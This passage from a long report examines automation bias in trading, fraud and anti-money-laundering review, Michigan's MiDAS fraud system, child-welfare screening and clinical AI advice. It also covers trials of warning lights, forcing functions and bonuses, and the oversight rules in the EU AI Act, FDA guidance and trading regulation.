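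When the market opened, senior staff saw large holdings building up in an account for trades that Knight's systems could not match to orders. The account had a $2 million limit, but exceeding it did not stop trading. The monitoring screen did not display limits or raise alerts, and it became slow and inaccurate when trading was heavy. The account also combined trades from several sources, so staff could not quickly tell where the trades had come from. Technology staff tried to find the fault while Knight continued to send orders to the market. The firm had no procedures for such an emergency.

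Senior staff had noticed the problem without an alert, so this was not an omission error. They were surely under severe time pressure by then, but the faulty trading had caused it. The SEC's account does not show how busy anyone was when the emails arrived.

### Traders who checked their models

Researchers have also observed traders on ordinary days. Beunza and Stark (2012), in *From dissonance to resonance*, report on more than 60 visits to the New York trading room of a large investment bank between 1999 and 2003. They focused on a desk that bet on whether announced mergers would go through.

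These traders used market prices to check their own estimates. Suppose a company's shares will be worth $50 if a merger succeeds and $40 if it fails. A price of $48 implies that other traders, on average, see an 80% chance of success. If the desk's estimate is 95%, either the desk has missed something its rivals know or its rivals have overlooked an opportunity.

One morning in March 2003, the desk bought shares in a small education company that was about to merge. Two hours later, the price still implied more doubt about the merger than the traders expected. The senior trader asked, "Are we missing something?" The team found nothing new in a news database, then phoned a broker, who indicated that other specialists were not trading the shares. The team concluded that the price did not reflect their rivals' doubts and bought more, and the merger later succeeded. Although they had 31 other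 deals in progress and were working quickly, the traders questioned both their own estimate and the price.

Two traders also entered the deal's data in parallel to catch typing mistakes. A similar precaution might have caught the number typed in the wrong box at Citigroup.

The same practice of checking prices had misled the desk in 2001, when General Electric planned to buy Honeywell. European regulators had never blocked a merger that American regulators had approved, so traders gave that risk little weight. The price hardly moved when newspapers began to report European concerns. The desk took this as confirmation and increased its bet. When the European Commission opposed the merger, the desk lost $6 million, and specialist traders as a group lost more than $2.8 billion. At least one fund profited by betting against the mergers its rivals were most confident about.

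Beunza and Stark were not in the trading room when the loss happened, and reconstructed it from interviews, press reports and prices. The case is not strictly automation bias, because a market price reflects other people's judgements and the traders used it alongside their own. But the check failed in a similar way to the Citigroup trader's. The rivals had overlooked the same risk, so the price reflected the same mistake and seemed to confirm the desk's judgement. Spending longer on that check would not have helped, even if the traders had been under a light load.

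### Recent findings on oversight

The FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) examined firms that trade with their own money. According to Finance Magnates' *UK Watchdog Puts Algo Trading Firms’ Risk Controls Under the Microscope*, the review covered ten firms, and compliance staff at some of them lacked the technical knowledge to challenge trading behaviour. Regulation Tomorrow's *FCA multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) reports that some firms had not clearly defined who was responsible for trading controls. Limited resources also slowed investigations of alerts about possible market abuse at certain firms. Slow investigations can do harm, but they are not over-reliance on automation, because staff may still reach the right answer.

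Deloitte's *Mind the gaps* notes that European Union guidance from February 2026 applies the same principles of governance, explainability and control to AI as to other trading algorithms. Davidson (2026) reports in *Financial Body Warns AI In Trading Needs Human Oversight* that an industry standards body expects AI to replace people in trading and therefore considers human accountability critical. Neither source provides evidence on how often traders follow wrong advice from AI, or whether they do so more when they are busy.

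### The orders nobody counted

The Citigroup case is enough to expose a design fault, because the trader could dismiss hundreds of warnings without scrolling through them. A hard block on the total value of an order would have prevented the sale, however busy the trader was. Citigroup added such a block, set at $4 billion, 11 days later. But a single case can't show whether a less busy trader would have noticed the $196 billion total.

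Calculating an error rate would require counting the orders that traders correctly sent or stopped as well as those they got wrong. Citigroup's internal auditors found in August 2020 that nobody was monitoring whether traders' overrides of soft blocks in the order-entry system were appropriate.

| Over one year | Desk A | Desk B |
|---|---|---|
| Orders that triggered a pop-up | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Mistaken orders among them | 20 | 2 |
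| Mistaken orders the trader stopped | 19 | 1 |
| Mistaken orders the trader sent | 1 | 1 |
| Share of mistaken orders sent | 5% | 50% |

If two trading desks each had one disaster, a regulator might describe the two in almost the same way, even if traders on one desk were ten times as likely as those on the other to send a mistaken order after seeing a warning. Regulators also tend to investigate the most damaging errors, so their reports are unlikely to include cases in which a trader or a hard block stopped the order.

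More case reports would not solve the problem. Suppose seven out of ten serious trading errors happened on busy days. If 70% of all orders were also placed on busy days, orders would be equally likely to go wrong on busy and quiet days. If only 30% were, an order would be more than five times as likely to go wrong on a busy day. Even that would not establish automation bias, because busy traders may just make more typing mistakes.

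## Error rates in fraud review at work

Fraud departments, unlike trading desks, record how many alerts the software raised, how many the analysts confirmed and how many they cleared. Finding out which decisions were wrong takes a second review, and the best public error figures come from a few cases in which a regulator or a scandal forced such a review.

Much of this evidence concerns money laundering, in which criminals disguise where their money came from. American banks must monitor transactions for it. When they find no reasonable explanation for a transaction, they must file a suspicious activity report, which doesn't prove that a crime occurred.

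### How many alerts, and how many are false

*Bank Secrecy Act*, a 2020 report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), examined 11 banks. One community bank reviewed about 7,000 alerts in 2018, or roughly 28 per working day, though GAO does not say how many people shared the work. The bank opened 60 investigations and filed nine reports, about one report for every 780 alerts.

The number of alerts is also a poor guide to the work involved. At another bank, most reports concerned customers who split up cash deposits to stay under a reporting threshold, and each took staff less than two hours. A third bank filed two reports about possible fraud involving older customers, and each took about 80 hours.

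Software can do much better than one useful alert in 780. *Detection, Attribution, Narration* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a model for finding money mules at OCBC, a bank in Singapore. Money mules are people whose accounts criminals use to move stolen money. The model scores 20,000 to 30,000 cases a week, of which analysts can investigate about 100. Analysts confirmed 61% of the alerts from the bank's older rules and 89% of those from the model. Although alerts rose from 211 to 302 a month, the number that analysts rejected fell from about 82 to 33.

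Card-fraud systems may operate under a similar limit. *Streaming Active Learning Strategies for Real-Life Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2018) describes one designed to raise a small, fixed number of alerts each day. In such systems, the length of the queue depends as much on the number of analysts as on the amount of fraud.

### Why rare fraud makes most alerts false

Even a good fraud model can raise mostly false alerts, because fraud is rare. A dataset in *Finding Needles in a Moving Haystack* (2019) contains 284,807 card transactions, of which 482 (0.17%) are fraudulent. At that rate, 100,000 payments would include 170 frauds. A model that flags 80% of the frauds and 1% of the legitimate payments would raise 136 correct alerts and 998 false ones, so 88% of its alerts would be false.

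| How the reviewer handles the 1,134 alerts | Correct decisions | Frauds released | Honest payments blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clears every alert unread | 88% | 136 | 0 |
| Confirms every alert unread | 12% | 0 | 998 |
| Checks every alert and is right 90% of the time | 90% | 14 | 100 |

The careful reviewer is only two percentage points more accurate than the one who clears every case unread and catches no fraud. A manager who tracked accuracy alone could hardly tell them apart, even though the careful reviewer catches 122 frauds.

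The wrong-advice error rate is even more misleading here. If an alert counts as advice to block the payment, the reviewer who clears every alert never follows wrong advice and has an error rate of 0%, while the careful reviewer has a rate of 10%. An audit that checks only for over-reliance would therefore miss reviewers who clear alerts unread.

More accurate software makes reviewers more tempted to confirm every alert. If the model flagged only 0.05% of honest payments, it would raise about 50 false alerts instead of 998, and 73% of its alerts would be right. Checking would then be worth less under the cost-benefit calculation described earlier. A reviewer who confirmed every alert would usually be correct, but the mistakes would affect about 50 honest customers.

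This makes OCBC's 89% hard to interpret, because the bank counts an alert as correct when an analyst confirms it. If the model were right about only 75 of every 100 alerts and analysts wrongly confirmed 14 of the other 25, the bank would still record 89%. The new system also gives analysts a written explanation of each score, which could help them find mistakes or persuade them to overlook some. Nothing suggests that OCBC's analysts wrongly confirm alerts that often, but their own confirmations cannot rule it out.

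Mistaken confirmations can also affect later alerts, because new confirmations go back into the model's training data. Zhang and colleagues trained the model partly on analysts' past decisions and partly on police seizure orders, which do not depend on the analysts. If analysts wrongly confirm alerts about a certain kind of customer, the next version of the model may flag more such customers.

### Michigan's unemployment fraud findings

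Between October 2013 and August 2015, Michigan accused tens of thousands of people of unemployment fraud through the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS). Some findings were fully automated, while investigators handled others.

Undark's *Government's Use of Algorithm Serves Up False Fraud Charges* describes how MiDAS searched the records of employers and claimants, flagged possible fraud and sent a questionnaire to an online mailbox that people may have had no reason to check. They had ten days to respond before the system sent a letter accusing them of fraud. If they did not appeal within 30 days, it began taking money from their wages and tax refunds.

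Michigan later reviewed 62,784 cases in which people had received a fraud penalty and not appealed. It published the results in *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017).

| Who handled the case | Cases reviewed | Findings reversed |
|---|---|---|
| The computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| The computer, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

The Associated Press (2017) reported a higher error rate of 93% in January 2017, when the state had reviewed 22,427 cases. If those were among the 40,195 in the final count, the rate for the rest was about 75%. Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) cites the state auditor for an error rate of 92%, because only 8% of appeals upheld the finding of fraud. People with a good case are more likely to appeal, so that figure probably overstates the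 overall rate.

Investigators may have received different cases, so the figures don't show that they halved the errors. For example, they may have seen more of the people who answered the questionnaire. The review also covered only people who had received a penalty, so it left out anyone an investigator had cleared. The 44% is therefore the share of investigators' fraud findings that were wrong. It is not their wrong-advice error rate, which would be the share of the computer's mistaken flags that they confirmed.

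The share of investigators' findings that were wrong can differ greatly from their wrong-advice error rate, which is the share of wrong flags they confirmed. Of every 100 findings that investigators made, 56 survived the review and 44 did not. If 85% of the flags they received were wrong, as in the cases the computer handled alone, and they confirmed every correct one, then the 56 correct flags would have come with about 317 wrong ones. Investigators would have confirmed 44 of those, or 14%. But if they confirmed every flag they received, their wrong-advice error rate was 100%. The state's figures are consistent with either careful checking or approval of every flag.

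Even the true rate would not show how many errors the computer caused. In most of the reversed cases, people had received benefits they were not entitled to but had not intended to commit fraud. An investigator who treated every overpayment as fraud would have made the same mistake without a flag from the computer.

The agency was busy. According to a September 2014 report cited by Government Technology, older cases made up a third of its workload and the backlog was expected to continue. But none of the published figures compare investigators' decisions at busy and quiet times. The Associated Press (2017) reported that by May 2017 Michigan had stopped letting the system issue fraud findings and had given those decisions to employees. The state later agreed to a $20 million settlement, according to the University of Michigan's Ford School (2024).

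### US Bank's missing alerts

US Bank, one of the largest US banks, limited its alerts to a number its staff could handle. In 2018 the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), part of the US Treasury, imposed a $185 million penalty on the bank. FinCEN's *Assessment of Civil Money Penalty* (2018) and the U.S. Attorney for the Southern District of New York's *Complaint* (2018) describe how the limits worked.

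The bank's software scored unusual activity each month and raised alerts on the customers or accounts with the highest scores. The bank fixed the number of these alerts in advance and cut it from 1,500 a month in 2004 to 500 by 2009. The software also applied 22 rules for suspicious patterns, and the bank capped the alerts from the six rules that produced the most. A customer could therefore look highly suspicious but raise no alert because others looked worse.

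For much of this period the bank had 25 to 30 investigators. An employee wrote that staffing alone increasingly determined how many alerts the investigators worked on. In 2009 the officer in charge of the programme warned that staff were already "stretched dangerously thin".

From 2007, the bank's investigators regularly examined a sample of cases just below the limits. These tests kept finding suspicious activity, and in April 2012 the bank stopped testing instead of raising the limits. Later reviews also found activity the bank should have examined.

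| Review | Cases examined | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The bank's own tests, year to November 2011 | Transactions just below the limits | 50% on average led to a report |
| Consultant's sample of capped rules | 68 accounts | 38% had no reasonable explanation |
| Consultant's sample of monthly scores | 97 accounts | 22% had no reasonable explanation |
| Review after a 2015 regulatory order | 24,179 new alerts | 9% led to a report |

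The bank's own tests probably gave the highest figure because they sampled the cases closest to the limits, which should be the most suspicious of those left out. The complaint gives a range of 30% to 80% for the same tests. The last review covered a much wider set, including money transfers that the bank had never monitored. The 9% from that review is still about 70 times the share of alerts that led to a report at GAO's community bank.

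The bank made an omission error as an organisation, since its investigators never saw these customers. It treated only customers with alerts as worth investigating, and then stopped the tests that showed others were too.

Unlike a doctor who innocently trusts a printed "normal", the managers had evidence that the missing alerts mattered. This is still the clearest case in fraud review of workload leading to missed problems. Short staffing led managers to reduce checking, whether or not any investigator was too busy to think.

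The limits could also have made the investigators look accurate. With fewer cases each, they might have decided nearly all of them correctly while the bank missed thousands of others. Their caseloads may still have been too heavy, though. When FinCEN later penalised one of the bank's executives, it said there were too few staff to review even the reduced number of alerts.

### Coinbase's backlog

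Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, fell behind on reviewing its alerts. The New York State Department of Financial Services' *Consent Order* (2023) reports that its monthly transactions in November 2021 were 25 times their January 2020 level. By the end of 2021, it had more than 100,000 unreviewed alerts, many of them months old. The backlog at Block, the company behind Cash App, grew from 18,000 alerts in 2018 to over 169,000 by 2020, according to the same regulator's order against Block, as quoted by BankersOnline.

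Coinbase hired more than 1,000 outside workers to clear its backlog of alerts, and told the regulator in April 2022 that the backlog was cleared. Its own checks had already found serious problems with some of the work. An audit firm then sampled the roughly 73,000 alerts that three of the contractors had cleared, and more than half of the sample failed the quality check. Of 186 alerts of a single type cleared by one contractor, 96% failed.

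These are the worst error rates in any of the fraud cases here, but they do not show automation bias, because the software had raised an alert and the reviewer closed it without a proper investigation. A failed quality check may also mean the reviewer reached the right decision but documented it badly. Coinbase chose these three contractors for the audit because it already suspected their work.

Haste may not have been the main cause either. If 1,000 people shared 100,000 alerts equally, each had about 100 to clear over several months, plus new alerts. Untrained reviewers can close alerts wrongly even without time pressure, and the regulator says training could not keep up with the number of workers. It also says contractors' quality controls did not always meet Coinbase's standards.

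### Call screeners who looked past the score

Child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, coped better with a faulty system. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, studied 11,802 calls to a hotline for suspected abuse or neglect. Staff decided whether each call needed an investigation. From August 2016, they saw a risk score from 1 to 20, which software calculated from government records. The highest-risk cases carried a "mandatory" label, and staff needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate them.

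The county later discovered that a fault had caused scores to be calculated with some wrong information. The researchers could therefore compare the scores staff saw with the ones they should have seen, in an experiment that would have been unethical to run deliberately.

Staff investigated 66% of cases labelled mandatory, and 57% of those that should not have had the label. They were better at noticing scores that were too low. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose true score was higher, compared with about 30% of the others. More than half of the underestimated cases they investigated led the county to offer services to the family, compared with 15% of the others, so staff seem to have spotted risk that the scores understated.

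The 57% is not the share of those cases that staff got wrong, because some of the mislabelled calls would surely have led to an investigation anyway. A true score just below the threshold still indicates a high risk, and staff investigated about 45% of all calls. Before the software arrived, they investigated 58% of the cases that would have received the label.

De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that staff did well because they had heard the caller's account, which the score did not include, could open the correct records themselves, and had done the job for years without a score. New staff who had always had a score might not have noticed the same errors. The study did not measure workload, so it cannot show whether staff were as alert on their busiest days.

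A bank could run the same kind of study on fraud review. If a broken data feed distorted its scores for a week, the bank could recalculate them and check whether analysts caught fewer of the distorted scores when the queue was long. It would need a record of the scores analysts saw and an independent way to tell which payments were fraudulent, such as later customer complaints or a fresh review by people who cannot see the score.

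### When an AI agent investigates first

Banks have begun to give analysts more than a score. *Co-Investigator AI* (2025) notes that investigators often spend several hours writing a single suspicious activity report, using information from spreadsheets, case files and outside databases. AI agents can now gather this material and write a draft. A bank in Omaha says its agents have halved the time needed to research alerts (Crosman, 2026, *How FNBO uses agentic AI to investigate financial crime*).

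Randall (2026), in *Can AI spot AML red flags?*, reports on a test of 14 AI models on money-laundering investigations. The best model had a pass rate of 43%. If a bank used it on equally hard cases and wanted 95 of every 100 investigations to pass, analysts would have to find and repair 52 of the 57 failures. Everyday alerts may be easier than the test cases.

Supporters expect the agents to reduce cognitive load. *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* (2026) proposes a system that recommends a decision and cites its evidence, which should leave investigators with less to hold in mind while they remain responsible for the outcome. Analysts at OCBC said that written explanations made alerts less taxing to assess. Neither the proposal nor the analysts' comments show whether reviewers catch more of the software's errors. A case may feel easier because the analyst is checking less of it, as with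 the medical students who reported low load and missed the dangerous medicine.

The explanations at OCBC draw on the ten facts that most affected the model's score and follow a format designed to list red flags. They will not include an innocent explanation that was missing from the model's analysis. De-Arteaga and colleagues raise a similar concern about the call screeners. If the software had displayed the information behind each score, the screeners might have noticed the fault, or they might have trusted the display and stopped opening the original records.

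*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) allows an agent that handles alerts to read the customer's data, write up the case and recommend a decision, but requires an analyst to approve every closure. Like a doctor's signature on an ECG, that approval does not show whether the analyst checked the transactions or read only the agent's summary.

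## Measures meant to keep people checking, and what the rules require

Requiring a signature does not make people check, so researchers have tried changing what people see, when they see it and how they are rewarded for thinking independently. Training alone has not been enough. Qazi and colleagues found that physicians followed planted errors even after a 20-hour course on AI.

### A traffic light on the advice

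In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, the same team then tried warning physicians while they worked. Seventy-two AI-trained physicians each assessed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had put clinically significant errors into three of the six recommendations. The control group saw the recommendations alone, while the treatment group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a medical benchmark and a rating of each recommendation, shown as a number and a red, orange or green light.

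The rating was the average of three language models' stated confidence in the recommendation. According to the trial's registration, the models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1, so one of them had also made the recommendation. The plan was to show red if the average fell below ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy, green only if it reached 100%, and orange in between.

Physicians who saw the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). In the team's earlier trial, flawed recommendations had lowered scores by about 14 points, so the cues may have recovered about half of that loss, although the two trials used different models and physicians. In both trials, the score covers more than the diagnosis, so it does not measure how much the error rate fell when the advice was wrong. The treatment group saw both cues, so either could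 have produced the improvement.

The wording of the accuracy statement may matter. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, Vicente and Matute found that telling people in a medical task how often an AI was wrong was more protective than telling them how often it was right.

A coloured light takes a second or two to read, which would suit a crowded emergency department. But the trial's planned session allowed about 75 minutes for six cases, and the trial did not compare busy physicians with unhurried ones.

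People may also come to rely on the light instead of the advice. Suppose 10 of 100 recommendations are wrong. A physician without a light checks 50 of the 100 at random and finds every error among those 50. With a light, the physician checks only the recommendations marked red.

| | Recommendations checked | Errors caught | Errors missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No light | 50 | 5 | 5 |
| Light turns red for 8 of the 10 errors and 9 sound recommendations | 17 | 8 | 2 |
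| Light turns red for 3 of the 10 errors and 9 sound recommendations | 12 | 3 | 7 |

With either light, the physician accepts every error it misses. The good light is still an improvement, and it saves time. Even the poor light would help a physician who would otherwise have time to check only one recommendation in ten.

The trial probably overstated how well the light would work in practice. The planted errors did not come from GPT-5.1, so it had a fair chance of detecting them. In ordinary use it would be rating its own mistakes, which the other two models might share. The merger traders' check against market prices failed for the same reason.

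### Making people answer first

Designers can also interrupt people before they accept advice, using what psychologists call cognitive forcing functions. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three with 199 online workers. Participants looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement for it. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation at once. Others had to answer first, wait 30 seconds, or click a button to see the advice.

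When the AI was wrong, people who saw its advice immediately chose the wrong ingredient it suggested 64% of the time, compared with 48% for people who had a forcing function. The experiment found no detectable difference among the three forcing functions, so it doesn't show that answering before seeing the advice works better than the other two.

| Ingredient to remove | No AI | Advice at once | Forcing function |
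|---|---|---|---|
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Correct over all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |

The error rate when the AI's advice was wrong therefore fell from 92% to 73%, but people working alone were wrong on only 51% of the same questions. Overall accuracy hardly changed. Since the AI was right on three-quarters of the questions, these figures imply that people's accuracy on that three-quarters fell from about 72% to 67%. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* makes the same point, that forcing functions also reduce reliance on correct advice.

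People tended to like and trust a design less if they did better with it when the AI was wrong. On the full task, which included choosing the replacement, only people who enjoy mental effort clearly benefited. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a later experiment with 373 people in which three forcing measures did not reduce bias from AI advice about psychiatric patients' risk of violence.

Doctors may do slightly worse when they answer before seeing the AI's analysis. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) gave 70 American clinicians written cases and a customised version of GPT-4. One group saw the AI's analysis first, and the other answered first. Their overall scores were similar, at 85% for the AI-first group and 82% for the other, compared with 75% for clinicians using only conventional resources. But the AI-first group scored 8.9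 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps. The researchers did not plant errors in the AI's analysis, so the trial favours designs that get people to use good advice.

Answering first took an average of 57 seconds longer per case, a difference that could be due to chance. The difference was 92 seconds when the researchers left out six clinicians, all from the answer-first group, who had not followed the instructions. Some of the six had pasted in the case without their own answers. Since some clinicians skipped the step even in a trial, a doctor with a full waiting room will probably skip it too, or type in anything that makes the advice appear.

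The AI also seemed to anchor on the clinicians' diagnoses. In a sample of cases, its supposedly independent analysis included all three of the clinician's initial diagnoses 48% of the time when the clinician had answered first, compared with 3% otherwise. A designer could prevent this by hiding the clinician's answer from the model.

In the *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, clinicians who had committed to a correct answer rarely changed it to a wrong one after seeing the AI's suggestion. Clinicians with the AI included the right diagnosis in their top three 57.5% of the time, compared with 77.1% for the model alone, so they lost far more accuracy by passing over good advice than by accepting bad advice.

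The best evidence on having people answer before they see advice, when they are under time pressure, is still the alien-puzzle experiment. In it, a timer raised over-reliance less when people answered first. None of these trials varied cognitive load. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) warns that too much disruption can raise load and lower performance. The practical objection is that these measures take time, as reflected in the title of a study of ophthalmologists' views on measures against anchoring, *If I Had All the Time in the World* (2023). A 30-second wait on each of 80 alerts would take 40 minutes of a fraud analyst's day.

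### Paying for independent answers

Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, argue that over-reliance is partly a problem of pay. If a correct answer earns the same whether a person works it out or copies it, copying saves effort. In their model, a rational person accepts the AI's answer when

P(AI) ≥ P(human) − λ ÷ (γ + β)

where P(AI) and P(human) are the chances that each is right, λ is the cost of the effort, γ is the reward for a right answer and β is the penalty for a wrong one.

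Suppose an analyst would be right 80% of the time and the AI 75%, the reward and penalty add up to £1, and working independently costs the analyst 10p in effort. Working independently gains only 5p on average before that cost, so the analyst copies the AI despite being the better judge. A bonus of 12.5p for each correct independent answer would be worth 10p on average, enough to cover the effort. If a queue raised the cost of effort to 40p, the bonus would have to rise to 50p to cover it alone. A fixed bonus could therefore become too small when the analyst is busiest.

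The researchers tested the idea with 180 online workers, who had five minutes to identify up to 30 distorted images. They could accept the AI's answer or solve the image themselves. One group earned 6p per correct answer. A second earned 3p, plus 3p if they solved the image themselves. A third earned 3p, plus 6p if they solved it themselves when the AI's confidence was low.

| | No bonus | Bonus on every image | Bonus when the AI was unsure |
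|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted the AI's answer without solving | 51% | 13% | 20% |
| Accuracy | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |
| Images completed | 25.4 | 26.9 | 23.6 |
| Correct answers, approximately | 16.3 | 17.0 | 15.4 |

Both bonuses greatly reduced reliance on the AI, but much of the extra independence was feigned. People with a bonus on every image often chose to solve it themselves and then gave the AI's answer anyway, and some said they did this for the money. The bonus rewarded any correct independent answer, including one that agreed with the AI, so it did not specifically reward justified overrides.

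Holstein and colleagues report that the targeted bonus significantly improved accuracy. The improvement was one percentage point, or 0.09 standard deviations, and a difference that small between groups of 60 people would normally be well within the range expected by chance. People offered the targeted bonus also reported higher cognitive load and completed fewer images. Multiplying accuracy by images completed suggests that they got fewer images right in the five minutes than people with no bonus. Everyone had the same time limit, so the experiment does not show whether bonuses work better or worse under pressure.

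A bank would also need to know which overrides were justified. Customers report many of the fraudulent payments that analysts release, but a payment that an analyst wrongly blocks may never be identified as legitimate. Paying analysts based on confirmed outcomes could therefore push them to block too many payments.

### Planting cases with known answers

A bank can avoid that problem by planting cases whose answers it knows. Airports similarly use software that inserts pictures of weapons into X-ray images of real luggage and then shows screeners whether they spotted them. A fraud team could give a known honest payment a high score, or hide a known fraud among payments the software recommends releasing, and see what the analyst does. The software would have to stop those decisions from affecting real customers.

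Suppose 20 analysts each review 60 alerts a day for 20 days, and 2% of the alerts are planted. That gives 480 test cases a month, which take 24 hours of work across the team at three minutes each. If analysts get 30% of them wrong, the bank will know the team's error rate to within about four percentage points, but each analyst's error rate only to within about 18. A month's results would therefore be a poor basis for judging individuals.

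Planted cases are also the most practical way to measure the effect of load. The bank could plant half of the 480 cases when the queue is short and half when it is long. That gives 240 of each, more than the 165 needed to detect a rise in the error rate from 30% to 45%, though the bank would need somewhat more than 165 if errors cluster in a few analysts. Planting may also make analysts more careful. That would help keep them checking, but the measured error rate would then be lower than the rate before planting began.

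Emergency departments are less able to use planted test cases. A fictitious patient would take staff away from real ones, and a false label on a real tracing could do harm. A hospital could put old tracings with known errors into a physician's signing queue, but each would be another interruption.

### Limiting the caseload

All these measures depend on people having time to check. If a proper check takes five minutes, an analyst with seven working hours can do 84. If 120 alerts arrive, the analyst has three and a half minutes for each, and a bonus or traffic light doesn't add time. A limit on cases per person protects that time but leaves excess cases, which nobody examined at US Bank. A limit prevents errors only if the employer also hires people, lets safe cases wait, or improves the software so that it raises fewer false alerts.

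An emergency department cannot limit how many patients arrive, so it would need staff it can call in. Handel and colleagues found that load changed testing mainly at the busiest moments, which suggests that adding staff at those times would help more than slightly lowering the average load all day.

US federal rules limit laboratory technicians who screen cell samples for cancer to 100 slides each in 24 hours. The rules also require a second reading of at least 10% of the cervical samples that each technician finds negative. No trial seems to have tested whether giving each person fewer cases reduces automation bias among emergency clinicians, traders or fraud analysts.

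### The European Union's AI Act

The EU's AI Act is unusual in naming automation bias. Article 14 (current wording on the European Commission's *Article 14* page) requires providers, the companies that supply high-risk AI systems, to design systems that people can oversee. Providers must also enable those people to remain aware of the tendency to over-rely on the output. Article 26 requires deployers, such as hospitals, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Support could include enough time, but the Act does not specify this.

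Neither duty applies yet. The European Union amended the Act in July 2026 through the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponing both articles without changing their wording. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems on the Act's list of high-risk uses, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other safety laws cover, such as many medical devices.

The list includes systems for triaging emergency patients, so software like that used by the Shanghai nurses would be high-risk in Europe. Software that reads ECGs would more likely fall under the later date, as a medical device. The Omnibus also lets the European Commission limit some of the Act's requirements for such products, including Article 14, if product law already gives equal protection.

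Fraud review at banks is largely outside these duties. The Act's high-risk list includes software that assesses people's creditworthiness, but not software used to detect financial fraud. The list also includes systems that public authorities use to grant, reduce or reclaim essential benefits, so a European version of Michigan's system would probably count as high-risk. It does not include trading algorithms.

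Many older systems will also be exempt. If a company puts a model of triage software on the market before the December 2027 date, the duties apply only if its design later changes significantly, and hospitals can keep buying copies of the unchanged model. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 whether or not their design changes.

The Act's AI-literacy duty already applies regardless of risk level, so it covers fraud teams. Before the Omnibus weakened the duty, employers had to do their best to ensure a sufficient level of AI literacy among staff. They now have to take measures to support its development, but do not have to guarantee any particular level.

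*Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) argues that the Act's focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes of automation bias. The evidence on training supports this argument. Technical standards could define "awareness" more concretely, but European Parliament Research's *AI Act* timeline, updated in October 2026, lists only one finished standard for high-risk systems, on quality management.

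### American rules on urgent medical software

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) treats lack of time as a reason to regulate decision-support software. US law exempts some of this software from regulation as a medical device if health professionals can independently review the basis for its recommendations and do not have to rely primarily on them. Software that analyses medical images or signals, including ECGs, does not qualify.

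In its 2022 guidance on clinical decision support, the FDA excluded software for time-critical decisions from the exemption from regulation. It reasoned that automation bias increases in urgent situations because users lack time to consider other information. The January 2026 revision kept time-critical software under regulation, but on the grounds that a professional is unlikely to have time for independent review in an emergency. It also relaxed the FDA's approach to software that offers a single recommendation when only one option is clinically appropriate.

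The newer reasoning is easier to defend. Experiments have produced mixed results on whether time pressure increases reliance on automation, but doctors need time to review a recommendation, whatever their attitude to machines. However, the guidance is not binding and concerns manufacturers, so a hospital can buy a fully regulated device and still give its doctors too little time to question it.

### Monitoring trading algorithms

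Trading rules come closest to addressing staffing. An EU regulation that has applied since 2018 requires firms that use trading algorithms to employ enough staff with the skills to manage them. While a firm is sending orders, both the trader in charge and an independent risk function must monitor the trading in real time. The monitoring system must raise alerts within five seconds of an event, and staff must respond in a timely manner.

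The US Securities and Exchange Commission's market access rule requires brokers to block orders that exceed preset financial limits or appear erroneous. The Commission found that Knight Capital had broken the rule. The rule also requires that surveillance staff receive immediate reports of completed trades, but it does not set how many people should read them.

Fast alerts are of little use unless people are free to act on them, as Citigroup's 284 unheeded alerts showed. The EU addresses this by requiring firms to have enough staff, but it leaves each firm to judge how many is enough.

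| Rule | Who must act | Names automation bias | Time for each check | Staffing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, from December 2027 or August 2028 | Providers and deployers | Yes | Not specified | "Necessary support" for overseers |
| FDA guidance on decision support | Software manufacturers | Yes | Lack of time brings software under regulation | Not covered |
| EU algorithmic trading rules | Trading firms | No | Deadline for alerts, not a minimum time for checks | Enough skilled staff |
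| US market access rule | Brokers | No | Not specified | No minimum number |
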